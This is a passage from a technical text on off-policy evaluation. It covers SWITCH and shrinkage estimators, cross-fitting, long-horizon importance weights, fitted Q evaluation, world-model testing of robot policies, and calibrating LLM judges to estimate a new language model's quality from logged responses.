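In the 2007 exchange, the statisticians Tsiatis and Davidian suggested using weights for cases with moderate probabilities and regression for cases with small ones, and Kang and Schafer endorsed the idea. Wang and colleagues developed a method of this kind for policy evaluation, called SWITCH. The evaluator chooses a threshold τ and treats each possible action in each context according to its weight:

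estimate = (1/n) Σ_i [ w_i y_i 1(w_i ≤ τ) + Σ_x psi(x|z_i) f(z_i,x) 1(w(z_i,x) > τ) ]

The symbol 1(...) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The formula reweights the logged outcomes where the weight is below the threshold, and uses the model's predictions instead where it is above. A threshold of zero gives the conditional model alone, and a very high one gives plain reweighting. A variant called SWITCH-DR uses the doubly robust formula below the threshold.

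Suppose the assistant answered only 1% of hard requests, and a model based on earlier tests predicts a 50% success rate for answers to hard requests when the true rate is 40%. With a threshold of 5, SWITCH reweights the routine answers and uses the prediction for the hard ones, which gives 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The bias is 0.05 and the standard error with 1,000 requests is about 0.01, so the typical error is about 0.05. The doubly robust estimate with the same prediction for hard requests has no bias but a standard error of 0.11. SWITCH is the better choice here unless the model's error on hard answers exceeds about 0.24. With the original log, where the assistant answered 10% of hard requests, that limit is about 0.07.

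The evaluator doesn't know the model's error, so the threshold has to come from the data. Wang and colleagues choose the one that minimises

estimated variance + (upper bound on the bias)²

Their bound assumes that the model could be wrong by the full range of outcomes, so for outcomes between 0 and 1 it equals the share of the target policy's actions with weights above the threshold. In the example, half of the target policy's actions have large weights, so the squared bound is 0.25. The variance of plain reweighting is 20.08/n, so even if the evaluator knew it exactly, the rule would switch to the model only in logs of fewer than about 80 requests. With 1,000 requests, it would keep the weights and give up the gain. The rule protects well against a bad model but makes little use of a good one. It also relies on the variance estimated from the log, which can be far too small when the records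 with large weights are missing.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ten classification data sets, with 500 simulated logs of each size. SWITCH-DR had the best overall results among the practical methods, and on some data sets its mean squared error was lower by several orders of magnitude. Its automatic thresholds did nearly as well as the best ones chosen in hindsight. SWITCH-DR beat both reweighting and the fitted model on the data set where reweighting eventually overtook the model, and it did about as well as reweighting on the data set where the model was poor. Its advantage grew when the researchers replaced half of the outcomes with coin tosses, because large weights magnify the added noise.

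### Shrinking the weights in the correction

SWITCH changes abruptly from one method to the other. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, keep the doubly robust formula but replace each weight w in the correction with a smaller one. They derive two versions by minimising bounds on the mean squared error:

ŵ = min(w, λ)

ŵ = λw / (w² + λ)

The first version is ordinary capping, derived from a bound that assumes nothing about the model's accuracy. The second version is derived from a bound that becomes tighter as the model improves. This second version barely changes small weights but nearly removes very large ones. With λ = 100, a weight of 1.11 becomes 1.10, a weight of 10 becomes 5, and a weight of 100 becomes about 1. In both versions, λ = 0 gives the model alone and a very large λ gives the full doubly robust estimate.

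On the original help-desk log, the second version with λ = 100 removes nearly half the bias from the regression with a common effect, giving an estimate of about 0.695. With 1,000 requests, the standard error falls from 0.038 to 0.021. If the predictions stay fixed, shrinkage has a lower mean squared error than the full correction in logs of up to about 500 requests, and a higher one in larger logs.

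Su and colleagues compared the two versions in 108 conditions, which combined nine data sets, six logging policies, and outcomes with and without added noise. With the best λ for each, capping was usually better when the evaluator had fitted a model, and the other version was usually better when f was zero everywhere. They therefore used the data to choose the version as well as λ. Their rule also estimates the bias from the model's actual errors, so an accurate model lowers this estimate more than it lowers Wang and colleagues' bound. In a test on ranked lists of documents, shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by a factor of at least 1.5, but the best λ chosen with hindsight reduced it much further.

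### Fitting the model to reduce the combined variance

Since the weights correct the model's bias, the evaluator might fit the model to make the combined estimate as precise as possible instead of making the predictions as accurate as possible. Farajtabar and colleagues proposed this approach, called "more robust doubly robust". If the target policy always takes one action, which the logging policy took with probability p, an error Δ in the predicted rate contributes

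Δ² × (1 − p)/p

to the variance, averaged over contexts and divided by n. In the original help-desk log, the factor (1 − p)/p is 0.11 for routine answers and 9 for hard ones, so the same error costs 81 times as much on a hard answer. If the model has to predict one rate for all requests, the best choice is the baseline of 0.41 from the discussion of self-normalisation, which gives a standard error of 0.036, where the more natural choice of 0.85 gave 0.047.

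The approach has been less successful in experiments. Su and colleagues compared it with fitting the same linear models by ordinary least squares, or by weighting each squared error by w or w². For the standard doubly robust estimate, the variance-minimising fit was statistically as good as the best in 65 of the 108 conditions, compared with 85 to 90 for the other three. When they also shrank the weights, it was as good as the best in only 18 conditions, compared with 62 for weighting by w². One possible reason is that such uneven weights make the fit depend on very few records. A model that works well in one formula may therefore work poorly in another.

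### Cross-fitting

The argument that the correction removes the model's bias assumes that the model was fixed before the evaluator looked at the errors. If the evaluator fits the model to the same records, the model's errors on those records are too small, and can be zero if the model is flexible.

Suppose z is the full text of each help-desk request, and a large neural network memorises the outcome of every answered request. Its predictions for those requests average 0.85, which is their actual success rate. Because it has learned nothing about difficulty, it also predicts an average of 0.85 for answering the escalated requests, so its estimate for always answering is 0.85. It makes no errors on the logged answers, so the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate is still 0.85, even though the weights are exactly correct.

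Cross-fitting avoids this. The evaluator splits the log randomly in half, fits the model on the first half and calculates the doubly robust estimate on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. The network's mistakes on hard requests show up in the half it was not fitted on, and the correction brings the average estimate back to 0.65. Wang and colleagues used this procedure for the doubly robust estimates in their experiments. A single split without the swap would also be unbiased, but it would use only half of the log for the final average. Splitting the log into five or ten parts leaves more data for each fit.

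A flexible model of the logging policy needs the same treatment. If it memorises which action the assistant took on each request, it assigns every logged action a probability near 1, and the weights lose their effect. This is unlikely when the probabilities come from simple counts of actions in a few types of context.

When the evaluator estimates both models, double robustness also lets each be less accurate. Robins and colleagues note that, under some regularity conditions, it is enough for both errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 records, n^(−1/4) is 0.1. Two errors of that size multiply to 0.01, about the size of ordinary sampling error, 1/√n. Either model alone would leave a bias of the order of 0.1.

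### Estimating the logging policy and the outcome together

If the logging probabilities are unknown, estimating them changes how much the outcome model can help. On the help desk, suppose the evaluator estimates the probability of an answer by counting answers within each type of request. The model's predictions then cancel within each type, so the doubly robust estimate is the same whether the model predicts 0.85 for every answer or the correct 0.9 and 0.4. The standard error is 0.036 in both cases. The outcome model doesn't improve the estimate here because the estimated probabilities already correct for the chance variation in the logging policy's choices.

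With many features, a fitted logging model makes only part of this correction. Lee and Paik (2024) designed an outcome model to make the rest in *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy*. They estimate the logging policy by maximum likelihood, then choose the outcome model's parameters to minimise the large-sample variance of the combined estimate, including extra terms for the effect of estimating the logging probabilities. If the logging model has the correct form, the combined estimate has the lowest large-sample variance of any doubly robust estimate that uses those estimated probabilities. If the outcome model is also correct, the estimate reaches the efficiency bound. In their simulations, it consistently had a lower mean squared error than the existing methods they tried.

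Liu and colleagues instead put their cautious regression into the doubly robust formula. This regression relies more on a default prediction where the importance weight is high. They call the combined method "triply robust" and report that it reduced errors by more than 50% in some tests with an unknown logging policy. Neither method guarantees a correct answer when both models have the wrong form, as they did in Kang and Schafer's simulation.

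## When many decisions lead to one outcome

Many outcomes depend on a series of decisions. Doctors adjust a patient's treatment every few hours, and a robot arm may need hundreds of small movements to put a cup on a shelf. The number of decisions is the horizon, H. At step t, the policy takes an action x_t based on the context z_t. A reward r_t and a new context z_{t+1} follow. The outcome y is the sum of the rewards. If only the final result matters, every reward except the last is zero.

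With a single decision, the mix of contexts was the same under both policies, because the action came after the context. With several decisions, this is true only of the first context. A doctor who gives higher doses on the first day will see patients in a different condition on the second. What does stay the same is how a context and an action lead to a reward and the next context:

p(sequence) = p(z_1) × Π_t p(x_t|z_t) × p(r_t, z_{t+1}|z_t,x_t)

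### How the weights multiply

To reweight a logged sequence, the evaluator divides its probability under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy. The first context and all the terms for rewards and next contexts cancel, leaving the product of the weights for the single decisions:

W = w_1 × w_2 × ... × w_H

Suppose a help-desk ticket passes through H decisions, and at each one the assistant either asks a question or suggests a fix. The logging policy chooses between them with a fair coin, and the target policy suggests a fix 90% of the time. Each fix then has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each question a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The mean squared weight of one decision is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. The coin tosses are independent, so the mean squared weight of a whole ticket is 1.64^H.

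| Decisions per ticket | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 6,098 |
| 10 | 141 | 71 |
| 50 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0000002 |

With fifty decisions, a typical logged ticket contains 25 fixes and has a weight of about 10⁻¹¹. A ticket typical of the target policy contains 45 fixes and would have a weight of about 10⁸. The target policy suggests at least 40 fixes in 99% of tickets, but the logging policy does so in only about one ticket in 84,000. A log of 10,000 tickets therefore has an 89% chance of containing no ticket with that many fixes. Even the lower sample-size threshold of Chatterjee and Diaconis, based on the KL divergence, is about 100 million tickets.

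In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) call this problem the "curse of horizon". They note that self-normalisation often reduces the variance but does not, in general, stop it from growing exponentially. The stroke and sepsis studies mentioned earlier multiplied weights in this way, which is why their effective sample sizes were tiny.

Product weights can still work over long horizons if the policies are very similar. If the target policy suggested a fix 55% of the time, the mean squared weight would be 1.01 for one decision and 1.64 for fifty. A single decision would also have a mean squared weight of 1.64 if the target policy suggested a fix 90% of the time.

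### Shorter weights, and what they assume

A decision cannot affect rewards that have already arrived. Per-decision weighting uses this by multiplying each reward only by the weights of the decisions up to that point:

estimate = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t (w_1 × ... × w_t) r_t

In the ten-step example, the mean squared weight is 1.64 for the first reward and reaches 141 only for the last. The method needs a log that shows when each reward arrived. It doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end, as when a ticket is either solved or not.

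Liu, Tang and colleagues remove the product altogether. They weight a reward by how often each policy reaches the context in which it occurred, not by the whole history that led there. If d_psi(z) and d_p(z) are the long-run shares of time that the target and logging policies spend in context z, the weight is

[d_psi(z) / d_p(z)] × [psi(x|z) / p(x|z)]

In their example, the contexts are arranged in a circle. The logging policy moves clockwise 90% of the time, and the target policy moves anticlockwise 90% of the time. Over fifty steps, the product weights have a mean square of about 3 × 10⁴⁵. But both policies visit every point on the circle equally often in the long run, so the first ratio is 1 everywhere. Only the weight for a single action remains, and its mean square is 8.1 however long the sequence is.

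This shortcut adds three assumptions. The context must contain everything from the past that affects the future (the Markov property). The logging policy must reach every context that the target policy reaches, and the long-run visit shares must exist.

The evaluator also has to estimate the visit ratio, because it depends on how the environment responds to actions. Liu, Tang and colleagues use a balance condition to estimate it. Across all logged moves that end in a given context, the visit ratio of the starting context times the weight of the action taken there must average to the visit ratio of the ending context. A log rarely contains several moves into exactly the same context, so the condition is hard to check directly. They instead look for a ratio that keeps violations of the condition as small as possible across a chosen family of test functions. These violations limit the error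 of the final estimate if the family includes the target policy's true expected future reward, so the method still depends on choosing a suitable family.

### When the shorter weights do worse

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020) show in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that removing factors from a product does not always make an estimate less noisy. They constructed three two-step problems in which the logging policy chooses uniformly at random and the visit ratios are known exactly. They then calculated the exact variance of each estimate from one logged sequence.

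| Problem | Whole-sequence weights | Per-decision weights | Visit-frequency weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.12 | 0.2448 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.5424 | 0.4528 | 0.52 |
| Third | 0.2304 | 0.2688 | 0.32 |

In the third problem, the order is the reverse of what one would expect, because shorter weights make each reward's contribution less noisy but can also stop the contributions from offsetting one another. As an extreme case, suppose the first step always earns one point and the second always loses one, so the total is always zero. With the fair-coin logging policy and the 90% target policy, whole-sequence weighting multiplies zero by W, so its estimate is always exactly right. Per-decision weighting gives w_1 − w_1w_2, which has a variance of 1.05, and visit-frequency weighting gives w_1 − w_2, which has a variance of 1.28.

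Liu, Bacon and Brunskill also prove that per-decision weighting has no higher variance than whole-sequence weighting if sequences with large weights also tend to have large weighted rewards. They expect this when the target policy is close to the best one. For long horizons, they show that under fairly mild conditions the variance of whole-sequence weighting grows exponentially, while in some cases the variance of the other two methods grows only with the square of the horizon. The counterexamples therefore matter mainly for short sequences with rewards that offset each other.

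### Learning expected future reward backwards

A conditional model can also avoid the product of weights. Fitted Q evaluation learns a function Q_t(z,x), the total reward to expect from step t onwards if the policy takes action x in context z and the target policy makes every later decision. The evaluator starts at the last step, where Q is an ordinary regression of the reward on context and action. For each earlier step, the regression predicts

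r_t + Σ_x' psi(x'|z_{t+1}) Q_{t+1}(z_{t+1},x')

which is the reward at that step plus the expected future reward from the next context. At the first step, the evaluator averages Q_1 over the logged starting contexts and the target policy's actions. If the process has no fixed end, the evaluator fits one function repeatedly, using each round's predictions as part of the next round's targets.

Suppose the help-desk assistant can ask for details before it answers or escalates a request, and that asking turns half of the hard requests into routine ones. The target policy always asks and then always answers. At the second step, the fitted success rates for answering are 0.9 for routine requests and 0.4 for hard ones. At the first step, each hard request that led to a question gets a target of 0.9 if it became routine and 0.4 if it stayed hard, so these targets average 0.65. The half of requests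 that start out routine stay routine and keep 0.9, so the target policy's value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.775.

The first regression can use requests that the assistant later escalated, even though the target policy never escalates. No logged sequence has to follow the target policy from beginning to end. In the fifty-step example, a log of 10,000 tickets probably contains no ticket with 40 fixes, but it contains about 5,000 examples of each action at every step. But the context has to satisfy the Markov property. If a fix is less likely to work after three failed ones, and the context does not include the number of failures, the method combines steps that have different chances of success.

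Errors accumulate because each regression treats the previous one's predictions as data. In a mild case they add up, so an overestimate of 0.01 at each of fifty steps becomes 0.5. A regression that extrapolates can also magnify the error it receives.

### Exponential data needs despite a correct model

With one decision, a correct linear model and logs that cover all its inputs are enough for an accurate estimate. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that this is not enough for long sequences. They describe each context and action by d numbers, called features. They assume that expected future reward is exactly linear in these features for every policy, and that the logs cover all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. Even so, any method may need a number of records of order

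(d/2)^H

to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error.

The proof uses a small artificial problem with eight features and ten steps. Each step has four ordinary contexts and one special one. In an ordinary context, the first action leads to the next step's special context. The logs cover both actions in every ordinary context but contain no special contexts. The special context's features are half the sum of the four ordinary contexts' features for the first action. Any linear model must therefore assign the special context half the sum of four equal values, which is twice one of them. The value doubles at each of the ten steps.

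At the last step, the ordinary contexts give a reward of +1 or −1, and the average reward is either 0 or 1/1,024. A policy that starts in the first special context has a value of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. To tell the cases apart, the evaluator has to detect an average of 1/1,024 in rewards of ±1, which takes roughly a million records, or about a trillion with twenty steps. Backward linear regression is unbiased here, but its variance grows exponentially, as it does for product weights.

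One could object that the target policy starts in a context that the logs don't contain. Wang, Foster and Kakade also prove an exponential bound for logs produced by running a single policy, though under a weaker linearity assumption. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes stronger coverage, with no policy reaching any context and action more than a fixed number of times as often as they appear in the logs. It also assumes that the model family contains the true value function. Even with three decisions, these two conditions are not enough to find a good policy from a reasonable amount of data, and the argument extends to evaluating a policy.

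Two stronger conditions make backward regression reliable. The first is that the data at each step resemble what the target policy would produce from the previous step's data. Wang, Foster and Kakade measure the mismatch at step h by a number C_h, which is at least 1, and their bound on the squared error contains the product of C_h over all steps. A mismatch of 1.1 at each of fifty steps multiplies the bound by 117, so using a model does not remove the problem of distance between the policies.

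The other condition, completeness, requires that for any function in the model family used as the next step's prediction, the family also contains the correct regression function one step earlier. A table with a separate entry for every combination of context and action, as in the help-desk example, always satisfies this, but a linear model or a neural network may not, even if it can represent the true answer perfectly.

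### Rolling a learned simulator forward

The second kind of conditional model learns how the environment responds to actions. The evaluator fits p(r_t, z_{t+1}|z_t,x_t), the probability of a reward and next context given the current context and action. To simulate a sequence, the evaluator starts from a logged context, draws an action from the target policy, draws a reward and next context from the model, and repeats these draws until the sequence ends. The average total reward over many simulated sequences estimates the policy's value. In the help-desk example, the fitted model would show that asking makes half of the hard requests routine, and the estimate would again be 0.775.

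A simulator does not contain psi, so one fit can serve any number of policies. Fitted Q evaluation needs a new series of fits for each policy, because psi is part of every regression target. Rezende and colleagues raised the same objection to importance weights. But the simulator has to predict the whole next context, while fitted Q evaluation predicts a single number.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that the simulator's errors can compound because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. If a simulated ticket has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, 39% of tickets will have gone wrong after fifty steps. As with any fitted model, a program that searches for the best-scoring policy may exploit the errors. The paper lists several remedies but finds that none eliminates the problem.

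The doubly robust estimate also extends to sequences. It starts from the model's estimate and adds the model's error at every step,

r_t + V(z_{t+1}) − Q(z_t,x_t)

multiplied by the weights of all decisions up to that step. Here V(z) is the average of Q over the target policy's actions. As with a single decision, the weights multiply any noise that remains, but here they are products.

### Benchmarks for long sequences

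Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments. The horizons ranged from two steps in simple graphs to 1,000 in the Atari racing game Enduro. They found each target policy's true value by running it 10,000 times, and repeated each experiment ten times. They then counted how often each method's error was within 10% of the lowest error.

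| Method | Share of conditions near the best |
|---|---|
| MAGIC, which mixes fitted Q evaluation with a doubly robust correction | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation alone | 23.7% |
| Visit-frequency weights | 19.0% |
| Self-normalised per-decision weights | 4.7% |

No method was consistently best. Mixing in a correction helped most when the model was badly misspecified, while fitted Q evaluation alone often did better with small samples, random environments or poorly estimated logging probabilities. Learned simulators did well in small environments with plenty of data, but were among the worst models when the contexts were images. In Enduro, no conditional model clearly beat averaging the logged outcomes, which ignores the target policy.

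Voloshin and colleagues also tested whether the horizon is the main cause of error. They started with a short horizon and similar policies, then increased either the horizon or the difference between the policies until the largest possible product weight reached the same level. The longer horizon made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, and the larger difference between policies made them about 100 times less accurate.

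Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, built a harder test from simulated robots and other control tasks, with 10 to 96 target policies per task. They ran each policy at least 1,000 times to find its value. They measured the size of each method's errors, how well the method ranked the policies, and how much an evaluator would lose by choosing the policy with the highest estimate.

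The tasks come from two collections. In RL Unplugged, the data cover the possible situations well, and the target policies were trained on those same data. In D4RL, the data come from several sources, such as human demonstrations and random exploration, and the target policies were trained separately. The correlation between estimated and true rankings was 0.69 on RL Unplugged and 0.25 on D4RL.

On RL Unplugged, both kinds of conditional model, the simulator and fitted Q evaluation, clearly beat the weighting methods on every measure. On D4RL, fitted Q evaluation had the lowest errors, but per-decision weighting and the doubly robust method ranked the policies better. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, only weighting ranked policies consistently better than chance. When the simulator did badly, it gave all policies similar values, whereas fitted Q evaluation failed by greatly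 overestimating poor policies.

These results don't show how well weighting works with recorded probabilities, because Fu and colleagues withheld the logging probabilities and the weighting methods had to estimate them. Some target policies always took the same action in a given context, so the researchers had to add a little random noise to them before they could compute weights. Target policies this narrow make the weights extremely variable, as the bell-curve example showed.

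Later work has kept much of this design. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), which proposes generating sequences with a diffusion model, tests methods on D4RL tasks with 768 steps and ten target policies of varying ability. Over that many steps, even a mean squared weight of 1.01 per step multiplies to about 2,080.

### Testing robots in generated video

Each real-world trial of a robot policy occupies a machine and requires someone to reset the scene. Since 2025, several groups have therefore evaluated policies inside learned video simulators, often called world models. The policy receives an image and chooses an action, the simulator generates the images that should follow, and the policy responds to those. At the end, a person or a vision-language model judges whether the robot completed the task. In an early example, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), the simulator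 reproduced arm movements well and ranked the policies correctly, but it struggled to show realistic contact with objects.

In a much larger comparison, Google DeepMind adapted its Veo video model to a two-armed robot and compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). Each episode lasted eight seconds at 50 commands a second, or 400 commands in total. Importance weights multiplied over that many commands would be useless unless the old and new policies were almost identical.

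The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The researchers also tested the best version with new backgrounds, distracting objects and unfamiliar objects to handle. Across these conditions, the predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated video, and the researchers say that generating consistent episodes of a minute or more is an unsolved problem.

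Other projects report similar or higher correlations. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its simulator on a robot's undirected play and found a correlation of 0.88, with 20 real trials per policy. With that many trials, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would fall short of a correlation of 1. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 matched sessions.

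The second figure comes from an easier test. The researchers gave the simulator the actions each policy had taken in the real sessions, so the policy never had to react to generated images. This tests the simulator's accuracy, but it requires running the target policy first to record its actions.

A high correlation can also hide large errors. A simulator that always predicted 0.5 plus a fifth of the true success rate would have a correlation of 1, yet it would predict 54% for a policy that succeeds 20% of the time and 66% for one that succeeds 80% of the time. Real simulators make such errors. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two of them overestimated success compared with a conventional physics simulator, especially for weaker policies, which narrowed the gaps between policies. In tests by *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline simulator showed robots completing tasks after they had failed to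 grasp the object. Further training on the effects of alternative actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

The likely cause is the same one seen with the careful agent in FuzzyBear. *GroundedDream* points out that a simulator trained mainly on successful demonstrations can overestimate success when a policy departs from them. The logs contain few dropped cups, so the simulator has little information about what happens after a bad grasp. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video. Technical settings can also affect the ranking. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some simulators reversed the real ranking of two robot policies when they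 used only two sampling steps to generate their images.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test, running five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in a conventional simulator and seven learned ones. The paper correlated each learned simulator's success rates with the conventional simulator's within each task, then averaged the correlations over tasks. The best learned simulator averaged 0.597, the next best 0.260, and two of the seven had negative averages. Rerunning the conventional simulator gave 0.942, so chance explains little of the shortfall.

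The learned simulators were also poor at showing where a policy stops working. The researchers chose 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the learned simulators understated the size of the change. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

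## Evaluating language models from logged responses

A language model is a policy. The context z is the prompt or the conversation so far, and the action x is the whole response. The outcome y is a human reader's grade or something the user did next, such as accepting the answer. A company with graded responses from one model may want to know how a newer model would score on the same prompts.

Unlike in the earlier examples, there are so many possible responses here that importance weights rarely work, but the evaluator can usually run the new model on the old prompts with little compute. Doing so removes most of the need for weights.

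### The weight of a whole response

A model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, so the importance weight is

w = exp( Σ_t [log psi(x_t | z, earlier tokens) − log p(x_t | z, earlier tokens)] )

Every token counts as a decision, so a response of 1,000 tokens has a product weight with 1,000 factors. Suppose the new model gives the tokens it writes a probability about 1% higher, on average, than the old model would. The average log ratio is then 0.01 per token, or 0.01 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, reweighting needs about exp(L) records, where L is the total for a response:

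| Tokens per response | L, in nats | Logged responses needed, exp(L) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 500 | 5 | 148 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,026 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 485 million |

These figures are rough minimums. If the log ratio is a sum of many small independent terms, it behaves like the log ratio for the shifted bell curves, whose variance is twice its mean. For 1,000 tokens, its standard deviation is then about 4.5, so the number of responses required could be anywhere from about 250 to 2 million. The mean squared weight, which is the safer guide, is exp(20), or about 485 million.

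To compute a weight, the evaluator has to run both models over the logged text and record the probability each gives to every token, a procedure called teacher forcing. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer this for their chat models. Among companies that host openly available models, it found reliable support only at Fireworks AI. Recording the old model's probabilities when it writes a response avoids having to run that model again, but the new model still has to score text it did not write.

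### What happened to the weights in practice

*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested reweighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The logging policy was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The four target policies were the same model with a new random seed, the same model with different standing instructions (a system prompt), the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful policy. Grades from OpenAI's GPT-5 for every response served as the true outcomes.

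| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | After stabilising |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% |
| Same model, new instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Unhelpful policy | 0.4% | 84.6% |

The first figure should be 100%, because the two policies are identical and every weight should be 1. The paper attributes the discrepancy to small differences between runs and rounding errors in the summed log-probabilities. If the errors are normally distributed, a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats per response is enough to produce this result. For a 1,000-token response, that corresponds to independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.037 nats per token. For the other three policies, the 4,961 responses had an effective sample size between 20 and 35.

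The researchers then stabilised the weights by replacing them with a combination of rising and falling functions of an easy-to-compute quality score, rescaled to average 1. This raised the effective sample sizes to between 82% and 99%, but the estimates still put only 47% of pairs of policies in the right order, while random guessing would get 50%. When the effective sample size is that high, the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate is close to the average logged grade whichever policy is being evaluated.

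The paper's explanation is poor coverage. For each target policy, it classifies responses as typical based on how probable their tokens are, using a standard that 90% of the policy's own responses meet. Only 19% to 49% of the logged responses met that standard for the three policies that differed from the logging policy. The paper recommends relying on logged responses only if at least 70% of them are typical.

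The paper's formula for the smallest possible standard error contains the factor 0.9/√β, where β is that share. This factor accounts for an increase of 1.3 to 2.1 times, but the paper reports total increases of 24 to 61 times. Most of the increase must therefore come from uneven weights among the typical responses, so a high share would not be enough to make reweighting safe.

Reweighting may still work when responses are short, the two models are almost the same, or the action is a choice among a few tools. It can also be the only unbiased option when the outcome is a user's behaviour, because no user has seen the new model's responses.

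### Sampling again and calibrating a judge

An evaluator who can run the new model can have it answer the logged prompts. These responses come from psi(x|z), so they need no correction, and the mix of prompts is unchanged. The evaluator then lacks only grades for the new responses. Human graders are expensive, so evaluators often use another language model, called a judge, to score the responses.

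A judge's scores are not on the same scale as the grades they replace, and judges often favour long responses. *Causal Judge Evaluation* therefore calibrates the judge. The evaluator pays for accurate grades on a small sample of the old model's responses, then fits a curve that predicts the grade from the judge's score and the length of the response. This curve, f, is a conditional model of the outcome. The estimate is its average prediction over the new model's responses:

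estimate = (1/n) Σ f(score_i, length_i)

The judge in the experiment was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5. The researchers compared 13 methods, using samples of 500 to 5,000 prompts and grading between 5% and 100% of them. The table gives averages over all these settings. The errors are on a scale from 0 to 1 and exclude the unhelpful policy.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly | Typical error |
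|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, self-normalised | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| Stabilised weights | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| New responses, uncalibrated judge | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| New responses, calibrated judge | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| New responses, judge calibrated with length | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights and length | 94.1% | 0.026 |

The stabilised weights have a small error despite their useless rankings, probably because the remaining policies have similar values and an estimate near the logged average is never far off. The doubly robust methods also use new responses, but their correction adds noise and little information because the weights are so poor.

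With 5,000 prompts and accurate grades on 5% of them, the calibrated judge ranked 99% of pairs correctly. This method cost about $4, while grading all 25,000 responses with GPT-5 would have cost $55. The experiment shows that a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one. Replacing human graders may be harder, since two models from the same company may share preferences that people lack.

The calibration curve is an estimate, and ignoring that makes the results look far too precise. When the curve was treated as exact, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Without calibration, they contained it 0% of the time. The researchers raised this to about 95% by refitting the curve on many resampled versions of the data and adding the curve's average error on graded responses that were not used to fit it.

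### When calibration does not carry over

Sampling responses from the new model removes the shift in actions from the estimate, but the evaluator fitted the curve relating scores to grades on the old model's responses. If that relation differs for the new model, the estimate is biased.

The calibrated estimate can be wrong even if the judge has the same error rates on both models. Suppose a judge passes 80% of good responses and 40% of bad ones, and half of the old model's responses are good. Then two thirds of the old model's passing responses are good, as are a quarter of its failing ones. These fractions depend on the old model's success rate, so they are too low for a new model whose responses are good 80% of the time. The judge passes 72% of the new model's responses, which gives a calibrated estimate of 0.72 × 2/3 + 0.28 × 1/4 = 0.55 instead of the true 0.80.

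Rogan and Gladen's older correction for imperfect medical tests avoids this by using the judge's error rates directly: (0.72 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40) = 0.80. It assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models. *Causal Judge Evaluation* compared the two corrections on pairs of Arena responses, where the first response was better 51% of the time. When that share was 30% in the graded sample, the calibration curve's estimates were 0.14 too low, and when it was 70%, they were 0.14 too high. The older correction's estimates stayed within 0.007 of the true share on average. When the shares matched, however, the older correction had a typical error of 0.032, compared with 0.009 for the curve, which uses the judge's full score instead of just a pass or fail.

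The paper's safeguard is to obtain accurate grades for about 50 to 200 of each new policy's responses and test whether the curve's average error is zero. Three of the four target policies passed. The unhelpful one failed because the calibrated judge overrated its responses by 0.31. When a policy fails, the paper advises recalibrating on that policy's responses or not reporting its value. In a separate test on programming problems, a model judging its own solutions overrated them by 0.065.

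Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 grades measure the average error to within about 0.04, which could exceed the difference between two good models. Errors in opposite directions on different kinds of prompt can also cancel in the average.

### Matching old grades to new responses by meaning

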